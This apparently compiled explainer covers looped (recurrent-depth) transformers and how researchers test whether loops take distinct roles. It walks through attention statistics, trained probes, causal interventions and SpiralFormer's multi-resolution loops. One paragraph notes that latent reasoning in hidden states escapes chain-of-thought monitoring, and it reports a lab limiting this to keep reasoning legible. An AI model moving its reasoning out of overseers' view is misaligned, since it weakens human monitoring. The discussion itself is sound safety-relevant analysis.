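# Probing looped transformers for loop-specific roles: attention statistics, trained probes and their limits

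## What is a looped transformer, and what would it mean for its loops to specialise?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights and runs once. A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before making its prediction. Researchers also call this design recurrent-depth or recursive. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, and since 2025 several groups have trained language models with billions of parameters this way.

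A looped transformer uses the same weights on every pass, so one might expect each pass to repeat the same kind of step, building on the previous one. But the passes could also specialise, with early ones working out how distant parts of a text relate and later ones working out local detail, or the reverse. Researchers have mostly studied this question using statistics computed from the model's attention and small predictors trained on its internal states.

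### Hidden states and attention

Each token has a vector, and the hidden state is the set of these vectors at a given point in the model. Every layer updates the hidden state using attention and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each token's vector separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Questions about long-range and local structure are therefore largely questions about attention.

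An attention head computes three vectors from each token's entry in the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. For token $i$ it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each available token $j$, divides by $\sqrt{d}$ (where $d$ is the length of these vectors), and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

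The matrix of weights $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention pattern, and $z_i$ is the head's output for token $i$. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask puts zero weight on later tokens, so that no prediction can use the text it is meant to predict. Each layer runs many heads in parallel.

Training fixes the weights that produce a head's queries and keys, but its attention pattern also depends on the current hidden state, so the same head can produce a different pattern each time it runs. The pattern determines only which tokens a head draws from. A head can put nearly all its weight on a distant token and still add almost nothing if that token's value vector is close to zero.

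### Running the same layers again

In the general form that Le, Doan and colleagues give in their survey *Looped Transformers* (2026), a looped model has up to three parts. A module $P$ turns the input $x$ into a first hidden state, a shared block $F$ updates that state $T$ times, and a module $G$ turns the result into a prediction:

$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{t+1} = F(h_t) \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, T-1, \qquad \hat{y} = G(h_T).$$

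A loop is one pass through $F$. $F$ usually contains several layers, and each loop runs all of them in order. In the models below, two layers A and B looped twice run as A, B, A, B, not A, A, B, B. A virtual layer is a single execution of a layer, so 2 layers looped 8 times give 16 virtual layers.

Looping saves memory but not computation. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, so it stores the weights of 22 layers but does the computation of 44. The benefit of the extra passes depends on the measure. Le and colleagues cite a comparison from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) between a 12-layer block run twice and an ordinary 24-layer model, both trained on the same amount of text. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3)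 but was worse at next-token prediction (a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40, where lower is better).

Many looped models also supply the encoded input at each loop, which is called input injection. If $e$ is the output of the layers before the loop, the update becomes $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, e)$. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual methods: add $e$ to the hidden state, or concatenate the two and project the result back to the normal width. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason for input injection by analogy with gradient descent, which starts from an arbitrary point and needs the data at every step to improve it. If the data were available only at the start, the result would depend on the starting point.

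Four models come up again and again in this field.

- Huginn-0125, from Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters and starts its loop from random noise, with input injection at every pass.
- Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues present in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), loops its entire stack of layers. It can produce a prediction after every loop, and a small learned gate estimates when to stop.
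- Retrofitted Llama began as an ordinary pretrained model, Llama-3.2-1B. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, kept its early layers for the entry, took later ones for the loop and the exit, dropped some in between, and trained the result further.
- Parcae, from Prairie and colleagues, constrains how much of the old state carries over from loop to loop, so that the hidden state can't grow without limit.

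The loop structures below follow Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*.

| Model | Layers before / in / after the loop | Loops in training | Virtual layers | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2 / 4 / 2 | 32 on average | 132 | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0 / 24 / 0 | 4 | 96 | no |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4 / 6 / 4 | 32 on average | 200 | yes |
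| Parcae (three sizes) | 2 / 2 / 2 to 6 / 6 / 6 | 8 on average | 20 to 60 | yes |

The computation in those loops matters partly because nobody can read it. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, called a chain of thought, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble. A looped model can do some of the same work in its hidden states. Saunshi and colleagues construct a looped transformer that reproduces $m$ steps of a chain of thought in $m$ loops, although Le and colleagues point out that the construction also needs extra token positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads. Blayney and colleagues warn that moving reasoning out of text makes models harder to interpret and control. In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, that OpenAI uses recurrent depth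 in part of its Astra model. OpenAI researchers said they had limited this use to keep the model's written reasoning legible.

### Where a difference between loops could come from

In $h_{t+1} = F(h_t)$ the loop number $t$ labels the states, but it is not an input to $F$. If the hidden state entering loop 2 happened to equal the one entering loop 5, the two loops would compute exactly the same thing, attention patterns included. Input injection doesn't change this, because $e$ is the same at every loop. So any difference between loops has to enter through $h_t$. (It follows that differences vanish at a fixed point, a hidden state that a further loop leaves unchanged.)

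The state can still reveal which loop the model is on. Huginn-0125 starts from noise, and its later states presumably look nothing like noise, so the state alone is enough to identify the first loop. Training could also build something like a loop counter into the state. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) showed that the architecture can implement one. They chose the weights of a 13-layer transformer by hand so that, run in a loop, it emulates a small computer with a program counter and conditional branches. Gradient descent may never find weights like those, so the construction doesn't establish what trained models do.

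Sharing weights does not fix what each loop does, as Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*. They trained a two-layer block, run eight times, to follow an eight-step path through a graph. They supervised only the final answer, so training did not require the model to advance one step per loop. When they applied the output head after every loop, the predicted position advanced mostly one node per loop on some paths and mostly two on others.

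Designers can also give the block direct access to the loop number. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a shared block that receives a depth embedding, a vector that identifies the current step. Geiping and colleagues tried a block that takes the step as an input and gave it up, because the resulting models could not extrapolate to more loops. Another option is what Le and colleagues call relaxed sharing, in which each loop has a few parameters of its own on top of the common ones. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, did this with low-rank adapters, small corrections to the shared weight matrices:

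$$W^{(\ell)} = W + B_\ell A_\ell ,$$

where $W$ is common to all loops and the narrow matrices $B_\ell$ and $A_\ell$ belong to loop $\ell$. In models of 300 million parameters the adapters helped only marginally with two loops and clearly with four or eight. The adapters do add parameters (between 1.1 and 4.3 percent), but an adapter common to all loops would simply fold into $W$. The gain therefore very likely comes from letting the weights differ, which suggests that strict sharing starts to bind as the number of loops grows.

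None of the four models in the table has a loop-specific signal or parameter, so any differences between their loops must come from the hidden state.

### Same function, different role

A few lines of pseudocode show how identical instructions can do different jobs.

```
repeat 4 times:
    if outline is empty:
        outline = summary of the whole text
    else:
        correct one sentence, using its neighbours
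```

The code is the same on every pass and contains no pass counter, yet the first pass reads the whole text and the other three read only neighbouring sentences. A log of the words the program read would show one long-range pass followed by three local ones. The loop body is a single function from state to state, and its role on each pass depends on which branch the state selects. A shared block $F$ could work the same way, since loop $t$ applies $F$ only to the kinds of state that arrive at loop $t$, and $F$ may behave quite differently on those that arrive at other loops.

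Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 repeatedly replaces $x$ with $(x + 2/x)/2$. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. There is no branch, and every pass does the same arithmetic on a better starting value. The early passes could still be described as coarse and the late ones as fine, because the first moves the estimate by 0.5 and the third by about 0.002.

Functional specialisation means that the shared block does different work at different loops, rather than the same work on a changed state. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, because a network has no explicit "if" and softmax can shift gradually from one behaviour to another. A lot of evidence that seems to show specialisation fits equally well with a block that repeats one operation on a changing state, as Newton's method does.

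### Three claims of rising strength

"The loops specialise" can mean at least three things, and they need very different evidence.

1. *The loops' statistics differ.* Some number computed from the attention patterns, such as the average distance between a token and the tokens it draws on, takes one value at loop 1 and another at loop 4. This is cheap to establish and shows little on its own. The size of the correction also differs from pass to pass in Newton's method, and a head with a strikingly long-range pattern may be adding almost nothing to the hidden state.
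2. *Different information can be decoded at each loop.* A predictor trained on the hidden state recovers some property after loop 3, say, but not after loop 1. A single repeated operation can produce this too. In the Newton example the third decimal of the answer is wrong after two passes and right after three. Besides, information can sit in a hidden state without any later layer making use of it.
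3. *The loops make different causal contributions.* Changing something inside loop 1 affects the output in one way, and changing the same thing inside loop 3 affects it in another. Establishing this takes an intervention, that is, altering an internal quantity during a run and observing what happens to the output.

When the weights are strictly shared, skipping a whole loop cannot test whether the loops specialise. Whether we skip loop 2 of 8 or loop 7, the model applies $F$ seven times to $h_0$, so the outputs are identical whatever the loops do. The intervention therefore has to change part of the computation within a loop.

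Unequal effects at different loops don't necessarily mean that the loops have different jobs. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Dropout*, fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on grade-school mathematics with one small adapter shared by all four loops, then switched the adapter on in one loop at a time. It cut the prediction loss by 12 percent when active only at loop 1 and by 32 percent when active only at loop 4. The two loops might do different jobs, or a change made at loop 1 might be weakened by the three unmodified loops that follow. But when the researchers randomly switched the adapter off at some loops during training, and scaled it up at the others to compensate, it cut the loss by 31 to 36 percent whichever single loop it was active in. This counts against fixed roles as the explanation, and much of the imbalance seems to have come from how the adapter was trained.

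### Two kinds of probe, two senses of scale

An attention statistic is a number computed from attention patterns with a fixed formula. Blayney and colleagues, for instance, measure how evenly each token spreads its attention over the tokens before it. Computing the statistic requires no training, and anyone with the same model and text gets the same number. But it measures only the property its author chose in advance and leaves out everything else about the pattern.

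To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network, collects its hidden states at some virtual layer, and trains a small model to predict a chosen property from them. Blayney and colleagues also do this. At every virtual layer, they average the hidden state over all tokens and train a linear map to pick out the right answer to a multiple-choice question, then test the map on questions it was not trained on. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form a simple map can extract. But the probe itself learns during training, so part of the accuracy may be due to the probe and its training data rather than the network. Attention statistics bear on the first of the claims above and trained probes on the second, but neither can establish the causal claim without an intervention.

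The idea that loops work at different scales can mean two things. "Scale" can refer to resolution, the length of the sequence a loop works on as a fraction of the full token sequence. For example, a model might run one loop on a shortened sequence in which each position stands for four tokens, and the next loop on all the tokens. "Scale" can also refer to the range of attention, which is how far back in the text a head draws from. A coarser resolution doesn't imply a longer range. On the shortened sequence, a head that attends only to the adjacent position draws on text up to several tokens away, while a head in a full-resolution loop can attend back to the first word. Machine-learning papers also use "scale" for the size of a model, but that sense isn't relevant to what each loop does.

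## What do the common attention statistics measure, and what do they miss?

A causal attention pattern over 1,000 tokens contains about half a million weights, and a looped model produces a new pattern for every head at every virtual layer. To compare loops, researchers reduce each pattern to one or two numbers. Most of these numbers describe either how widely a head spreads its weight or how much of it goes to nearby tokens. The two properties are easy to confuse, and some of the statistics take surprising values even for very simple heads.

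### Entropy by row and by key

Row $i$ of an attention pattern is a probability distribution over the tokens that token $i$ can read, and the Shannon entropy of that distribution measures its spread:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij} .$$

This row entropy is 0 if token $i$ puts all its weight on a single token, and $\log k$ if it splits its weight equally among $k$ tokens.

Later tokens have more to read from, so their entropy can go higher. Blayney and colleagues correct for this by dividing each row's entropy by the largest value it could take, $\log i$. The average over rows is their Mixing Score:

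$$\text{Mixing Score} = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{H_i}{\log i} ,$$

where $n$ is the length of the sequence. The sum starts at 2 because the first token can read only itself. A score of 1 means that every token spreads its weight evenly over everything available. A score of 0 means that every token reads from just one token, which, as Blayney and colleagues note, could be itself, the one before it, or a single token that all the others read. So the score reflects how many tokens a head reads from, and nothing about where they are.

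*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that needs less computation. It takes the entropy of only the last row, because a language model gathers the context for its next prediction at the last token, and divides it by $\log n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. This puts short and long texts on one scale, but the same value then corresponds to very different numbers of tokens. A token that attends equally to $n^h$ of the $n$ tokens has a normalised entropy of $h$. At $h = 0.5$, that is about 9 tokens of a 78-token maths problem and about 57 tokens of a 3,287-token document (the average lengths of two of the paper's benchmarks).

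The order of operations matters too. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *SpiralFormer*, a looped transformer whose loops run at different resolutions, average the pattern over queries first and take the entropy afterwards:

$$p(k) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \alpha_{qk}, \qquad H_{\text{key}} = -\frac{1}{\log n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} p(k) \log p(k) .$$

Here $p(k)$ is the share of the head's total attention that token $k$ receives, and $H_{\text{key}}$ is the key-marginal entropy. Yu and colleagues interpret a low value as selective attention and a high value as broad or global attention. But averaging loses the information about which token the attention came from. If a thousand tokens each attend to one different token, $H_{\text{key}}$ is high even though no single token attends broadly.

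A standard identity from information theory makes this precise. Before normalisation,

$$-\sum_k p(k) \log p(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\alpha_i \,\|\, p) ,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is row $i$ and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The first term is the average row entropy. The second is large when different tokens read from different places. Key-marginal entropy adds the two together, so a high value can come from either.

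### Local mass, neighbourhoods and distances between patterns

Neither entropy contains any notion of distance. Yu and colleagues add one with Local Attention Mass, the average share of weight that falls in a window of $M$ tokens just before the query:

$$\text{LAM} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \; \sum_{k=\max(1,\,q-M)}^{q-1} \alpha_{qk} .$$

The window excludes the query's own position, so a token's attention to itself does not count as local. $M$ is 32 at full resolution, and Yu and colleagues reduce it proportionally for loops that run on shortened sequences.

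Position in the sequence isn't always the right kind of nearness. Shen, Su and Kyrillidis (2026), in *One Model, Two Roles*, study a small recurrent transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. If we write out a Sudoku grid row by row, the top and bottom cells of a column are 72 positions apart, yet the rules connect them directly. Shen and colleagues therefore define the neighbourhood $\mathcal{N}(q)$ of a Sudoku cell as the 20 other cells in its row, column or box, and measure the attention mass inside it:

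$$m(q) = \sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(q)} \alpha_{qk}, \qquad \rho(q) = \frac{m(q)}{|\mathcal{N}(q)|} .$$

The second quantity is density, the attention mass per cell. It is needed for mazes because the neighbourhoods being compared differ in size, with 4, 8 and 24 cells. A head that spreads its weight evenly over a maze of 900 cells puts six times as much mass on the 24-cell neighbourhood as on the 4-cell one, but the density is $1/900$ in both.

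All of these statistics summarise one pattern at a time. To compare two patterns $A$ and $B$ directly, Blayney and colleagues use the Frobenius distance, which is the ordinary Euclidean distance between two matrices:

$$\|A - B\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (a_{ij} - b_{ij})^2} .$$

It is the strictest of the measures, since it reaches zero only if each attention weight is the same in both loops. It also requires attention patterns of the same size, so it can't directly compare a loop on a shortened sequence with one on the full sequence.

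### Four heads on eight tokens

A small example, calculated directly rather than taken from any of the papers, shows how far these statistics can diverge. It uses a causal sequence of eight tokens and a window of 1, so only the immediately preceding token counts as local. Logarithms are to base 2, so $\log 8 = 3$.

In a previous-token head, every token puts all its weight on the token before it. Token 1 has nothing before it and reads itself. Each row has a single non-zero entry, so every row entropy is 0. Token 1 receives the full weight of two queries (its own and token 2's), tokens 2 to 7 receive one each, and token 8 receives none. The key-marginal entropy is therefore

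$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{8}\log_2 4 + 6 \cdot \tfrac{1}{8}\log_2 8}{3} = \frac{0.5 + 2.25}{3} = 0.92 .$$

Seven of the eight rows put all their weight in the window, which gives a local mass of $7/8 = 0.88$.

If every token instead attends only to the first token, each row entropy is again 0. The key-marginal entropy is also 0 because all the attention goes to one key. Only token 2 has the first token inside its window, so the local mass is $1/8 \approx 0.13$.

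In a uniform head, token $i$ gives a weight of $1/i$ to each token it can see, and every normalised row entropy is 1. Token $k$ receives a share of

$$p(k) = \frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{8}\right),$$

which comes to 0.340, 0.215, 0.152, 0.111, 0.079, 0.054, 0.033 and 0.016 for the eight tokens. The entropy of these shares is 2.55 bits, and $2.55/3 = 0.85$. The local mass is $\frac{1}{8}(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{8}) = 1.718/8 = 0.21$.

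In the last case, each token attends only to itself. Every row has an entropy of 0, each key receives one eighth of the total attention, and no attention falls in the window.

| Head | Mixing Score | Key-marginal entropy | Local mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| First token | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Uniform | 1 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Self | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By key-marginal entropy, the previous-token head looks more diffuse than the uniform head, even though it reads only one token per query and the uniform head reads all visible tokens equally. The self-reading head, which moves no information between tokens, looks the most diffuse of the four. This follows from the identity above. The previous-token head's 2.75 bits come entirely from different tokens reading different places, while the uniform head's 2.5 bits consist of 1.9 bits of row entropy and only 0.6 from differences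 between rows. (The uniform head falls short of 3 bits because the causal mask lets more queries see the early tokens than the late ones.) The ordering is the same at 4,096 tokens, where the previous-token head has a normalized score of almost exactly 1 and the uniform head about 0.95.

A fall in key-marginal entropy from one loop to the next doesn't show that tokens have become more selective, because they may have started reading the same few places instead of each reading its own neighbour. The Mixing Score avoids this problem, but it gives three of the four heads the same value. Low local mass is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a head reads from far away, that it reads everywhere, or that each token reads itself. Together, the three statistics distinguish these four heads, but real heads mix such patterns in varying proportions.

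The Frobenius distance treats a shift of one position like a jump to the start of the text. The previous-token and first-token heads agree in their first two rows and differ in the other six. Each differing row contributes $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ to the sum, so the distance is $\sqrt{12} = 3.46$. A head that reads two tokens back instead of one is also 3.46 away from the previous-token head. A small distance is good evidence that two loops attend in the same way, but a large one shows only that their attention differs, without showing how.

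### The size of what a head reads

A head's output also depends on the vectors that its weights multiply, and Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, show how much this can matter. They write a head's output as a sum of transformed input vectors:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V) W^O ,$$

where $W^V$ and $b^V$ produce the value vector and $W^O$ maps it back to the width of the hidden state. As a measure of what token $j$ contributes to token $i$, they propose the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of $\alpha_{ij}$ alone.

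Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the first token, whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 on the previous token, whose vector has length 2. Multiplying each weight by the vector's length gives contributions of 0.09 and 0.2. The weights alone make the head look focused on the start of the text, but about 70 percent of the total contribution is local, from the previous token.

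Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar effect on a large scale in BERT, an ordinary 12-layer transformer from 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The lengths $\|f(x)\|$ within a head typically varied by a modest amount, about 22 percent around their mean, but for some tokens they varied systematically with attention weight. For the special token that separates two passages, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to have the smallest vectors for it. The effect was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25) and almost absent for ordinary words (−0.06). Earlier studies had reported that BERT gives a great deal of attention weight to separators and punctuation, but by the length measure these tokens contribute rather little.

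In a looped transformer the vectors $f(x_j)$ change with the hidden state, so two loops could have identical attention patterns and still move different amounts of information. Many models normalise the hidden state before attention. This limits such changes but doesn't rule them out, because $f$ stretches some directions more than others. Chen and colleagues loop a few selected heads rather than a whole block, and for one of these heads they track attention weight times value length over successive passes. On one example text, the contributions shift from grammatical words towards words relevant to the answer. We can't tell from the product alone whether the weights or the values caused this shift.

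Lengths are also incomplete because they leave out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses.

Attention statistics also don't show where information originally came from. After the first few virtual layers, the hidden state at token $j$ already contains information that attention brought in from other tokens. A block with a single previous-token head, run four times, can carry information from token 4 to token 8, even though each run attends only to the previous token. A late loop that looks strictly local may therefore be picking up long-range information that earlier loops moved to a neighboring token. Some methods try to account for this by tracing attention through successive layers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that one such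 method, which treats attention as a flow through a network, agrees better than raw attention does with the effects of removing parts of the input.

### Attention sinks and dormant heads

Softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. In many models it goes to one token, often the first in the text, called an attention sink. If the sink's transformed vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state and is dormant on that input.

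BERT's separator seems to work this way. Earlier researchers suggested that a head attends to it as a "no-op", a way to do nothing, and found that changing how much attention it received barely affected BERT's predictions. The small vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured support that interpretation.

Sinks seriously complicate the search for long-range and local loops. The first token is, on average, far from the query, so a dormant head looks like a long-range head with very little local mass. If a head is dormant at loop 1 and reads the previous token at loop 3, its local mass rises from near zero to near one. That rise reflects the head becoming active, but it could easily be mistaken for a shift from distant structure to local detail. The Mixing Score would be 0 for both patterns, so it would not show the change.

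A partial remedy would be to replace each weight with the length of its contribution, rescale the rows to sum to one, and compute the same statistics on the result. The Mixing Score, Local Attention Mass and the neighbourhood measures all use raw weights in their original definitions.

### Averages over heads and inputs

Most published curves average over many attention patterns, which can hide differences or create false ones. Suppose a layer has 16 heads, of which 4 attend uniformly and 12 are dormant. Its mean Mixing Score is 0.25, the same as that of a layer whose 16 heads all score 0.25. If four different heads were the active ones at the next loop, the mean would not change.

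Among the studies of recurrent models, Blayney and colleagues average their Frobenius distances over heads and inputs, and Shen and colleagues average over the eight heads of each layer. Yu and colleagues keep the heads separate and plot the distribution across them, but each head's value is an average over 500 text samples. A head that attends to the previous token on half of the samples and the first token on the other half would have an intermediate average local mass that it doesn't have on any single sample.

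### What does high entropy mean?

Even when row entropy correctly identifies a head that reads from many tokens, researchers disagree about what such a head does. Chen and colleagues argue that high-entropy heads are "pivotal hubs for semantic integration rather than noise". But such a head might also just blend everything into an uninformative average.

Their evidence comes from Qwen3-0.6B, an ordinary language model with 28 layers of 16 heads. They measured last-token entropy on 11 tasks and selected four heads whose entropy stayed above 0.5 on every task and three whose entropy stayed below 0.06. In example texts, the high-entropy heads attended to relevant words scattered across the problem. They then disabled each group and compared the results with those from disabling random groups of three or four heads.

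| Benchmark | Intact model | High-entropy heads off | Low-entropy heads off | Random heads off (four sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27 | 5 | 25 | 20 to 25 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 32 | 7 | 29 | 27 to 37 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.5 | 18 | 46 | 45.5 to 50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (long documents) | 13.7 | 11 | 14.2 | 12.2 to 14.5 |
| Finding a fact in a long text | 81 | 69 | 80 | 72 to 84 |

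The large drops show that these four heads matter, but it is much less clear that they matter because of their entropy. Three of the four are in layer 1 and the fourth is in layer 2, so any damage passes through all the later layers. The random sets contain only one layer-1 head between them, and most of their heads are in layer 4 or later. A fair control would have disabled other heads from the same two layers. Chen and colleagues also trained a model from scratch and found that every head in its first layer kept an entropy close to 1 throughout training, so high entropy may simply be typical of first-layer heads. And if the four heads served to integrate widely scattered information, one might expect performance to drop most on the long-document tasks, but it dropped least on them.

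Chen and colleagues cite HIES, a 2025 pruning method that removed high-entropy heads and reportedly kept performance stable. They reasonably object that its tests covered only simple sentiment classification, but the two findings remain unreconciled.

They also offer a theoretical reason to loop high-entropy heads. In their approximation, repeated passes settle faster when tokens put less weight on themselves, and high entropy limits how much weight a token can put on itself. But low entropy does not mean that tokens put a lot of weight on themselves. In the eight-token example, the weights that tokens put on themselves add up to 1 for the previous-token head and 2.72 for the uniform head. By this argument, the previous-token head should be the better one to loop, even though its entropy is zero.

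Low entropy is no easier to interpret than high entropy. Chen and colleagues describe their low-entropy heads as showing sink behaviour and focusing on local tokens. These are the first-token and previous-token heads of the example, which have the same row entropy but attend to different tokens.

### Is attention an explanation?

These problems relate to an older dispute over whether attention weights explain anything about a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that they mostly don't. They tested recurrent networks with an attention layer on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The learned weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the learned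 weights, then searched for weights that were as different as possible but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found very different weights that gave the same prediction. On this reasoning, if a model would have given the same answer while attending to quite different words, we can't say it gave that answer because of the words it attended to.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation result but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each input, without using the part of the network that computes them, so they didn't show that a trained model could produce such weights and still work. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces each review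 to a single number, so it's unsurprising that many weightings give the same answer.

They supported this with four tests on classifiers built from LSTM recurrent networks. To see whether the tasks needed attention, they fixed the weights to be uniform. On a news-topic dataset, the F1 score, a standard measure of classification accuracy, barely changed (0.964 with learned attention, 0.960 with uniform weights), so swapping the weights there couldn't have revealed much. On predicting diabetes from hospital records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the same model from eight random starting points. On some data, the attention weights varied so much between runs that the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found no longer looked exceptional.

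Next they gave the LSTM's learned attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. On film reviews this network scored 0.905 with those weights and 0.863 with uniform ones, so the learned weights carried usable information about which words matter. Finally, they trained complete models to match the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, which partly supports Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, one such model attended very differently and still scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. But when they gave weights from models trained this way to the simpler network, its score fell to 0.700, well below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights.

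Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Attention can offer a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, without offering a faithful one, which describes what actually produced the prediction. Assigning roles to loops requires a faithful explanation. The finding about random starting points also applies to loops, because a statistic that differs no more between loop 1 and loop 4 than between two training runs is little evidence of what looping does in general.

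The correlation test has problems of its own. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that explanation methods are prone to disagree with one another, and in that case a mismatch between attention and any one of them is weak evidence against attention. (In Jain and Wallace's own experiments, however, the gradient-based measures did agree well with the effect of deleting words.)

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the matter. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) calls past attempts to resolve it inconclusive, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people now often treat attention as a visualisation aid rather than a definitive explanation. Many researchers now combine the weights with other information. Some newer methods include vector lengths and the feed-forward network. Others multiply the weights by gradients, as *Integrating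 attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that such combinations generally do better than attention alone.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a more recent paper, shows how uninformative raw attention weights can be. It examines what happens when a user tells a language model not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model was most likely to use the word, it gave "Do not" 0.6 percent of its attention whether or not it complied. The forbidden word received 1.1 percent when the model failed to comply and 1.2 percent when it complied. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, not a direct sign that the model uses the information. The percentages are averages over all heads and layers, though, so they could hide a few heads whose attention did differ between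 the two outcomes.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the original debate concerned small classifiers rather than models that generate text. It uses a more direct test, shifting attention inside a language model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers can do the same with looped models by patching attention patterns from one loop or run into another.

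## Does running each loop at a different resolution give it a different role?

Yu and colleagues make the most explicit claim that a looped transformer handles distant structure first and local detail later. Their SpiralFormer runs its early loops on a shortened version of the text and its last loop on every token. They reason that working out a text's overall structure shouldn't require comparing every pair of tokens, so the early loops can work with summaries that each cover several tokens, which uses less compute. In the trained model, attention became more local from loop to loop. But changing the resolution also changes what the attention statistics measure, so some of the shift would appear even if every head behaved identically at every loop.

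### One loop, step by step

Yu and colleagues probed a SpiralFormer from their 410M size class. The class is named after the size of the ordinary model it is compared with, while looping reduces the SpiralFormer's own count to 307 million parameters. It has four layers before the loop, eight in the shared block and four after the loop. By default, the shared block runs at resolutions of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so on a text of 4,096 tokens the four loops process 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 positions. These positions are better called slots, since each stands for eight tokens in the first loop and one in the last.

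Each loop begins by cutting the text into chunks of $g$ tokens, where $g$ is 8, 4, 2 or 1, and pooling each chunk into a slot. A small linear scorer rates the tokens in the chunk, softmax turns the ratings into weights $a_i$, and the slot's vector is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors:

$$z_j = \sum_{i \in \text{chunk } j} a_i h_i .$$

The shared block $F$ then runs on the slots exactly as it would on tokens, giving $\hat{z} = F(z)$, so the slots attend to each other inside the block.

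Next, the model has to turn one output per slot into one update per token. A second linear map, the router, looks at the slot's output and predicts what share $\beta_i$ each of the chunk's positions should get. The shares sum to one, and the update is

$$u_i = \sqrt{g}\, \beta_i\, \hat{z}_j .$$

The factor $\sqrt{g}$ keeps updates at different resolutions roughly comparable in size. With equal shares, each token receives $1/\sqrt{g}$ of the slot's output, or about 0.35 in the first loop and all of it in the last.

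Adding the updates directly would break the rule that no token may use later text. Suppose $g = 4$, so that tokens 1 to 4 form the first chunk. The first slot's output depends on all four tokens, so adding it to token 1 would give that token information about tokens 2, 3 and 4. SpiralFormer avoids this by moving every update $g - 1$ places to the right, here three. The update meant for token 1 goes to token 4, which may use tokens 1 to 4, and the updates meant for tokens 2, 3 and 4 go to tokens 5, 6 and 7. Tokens 1 to 3 get no update from this loop. Yu and colleagues prove that $g - 1$ is the smallest shift that works in general.

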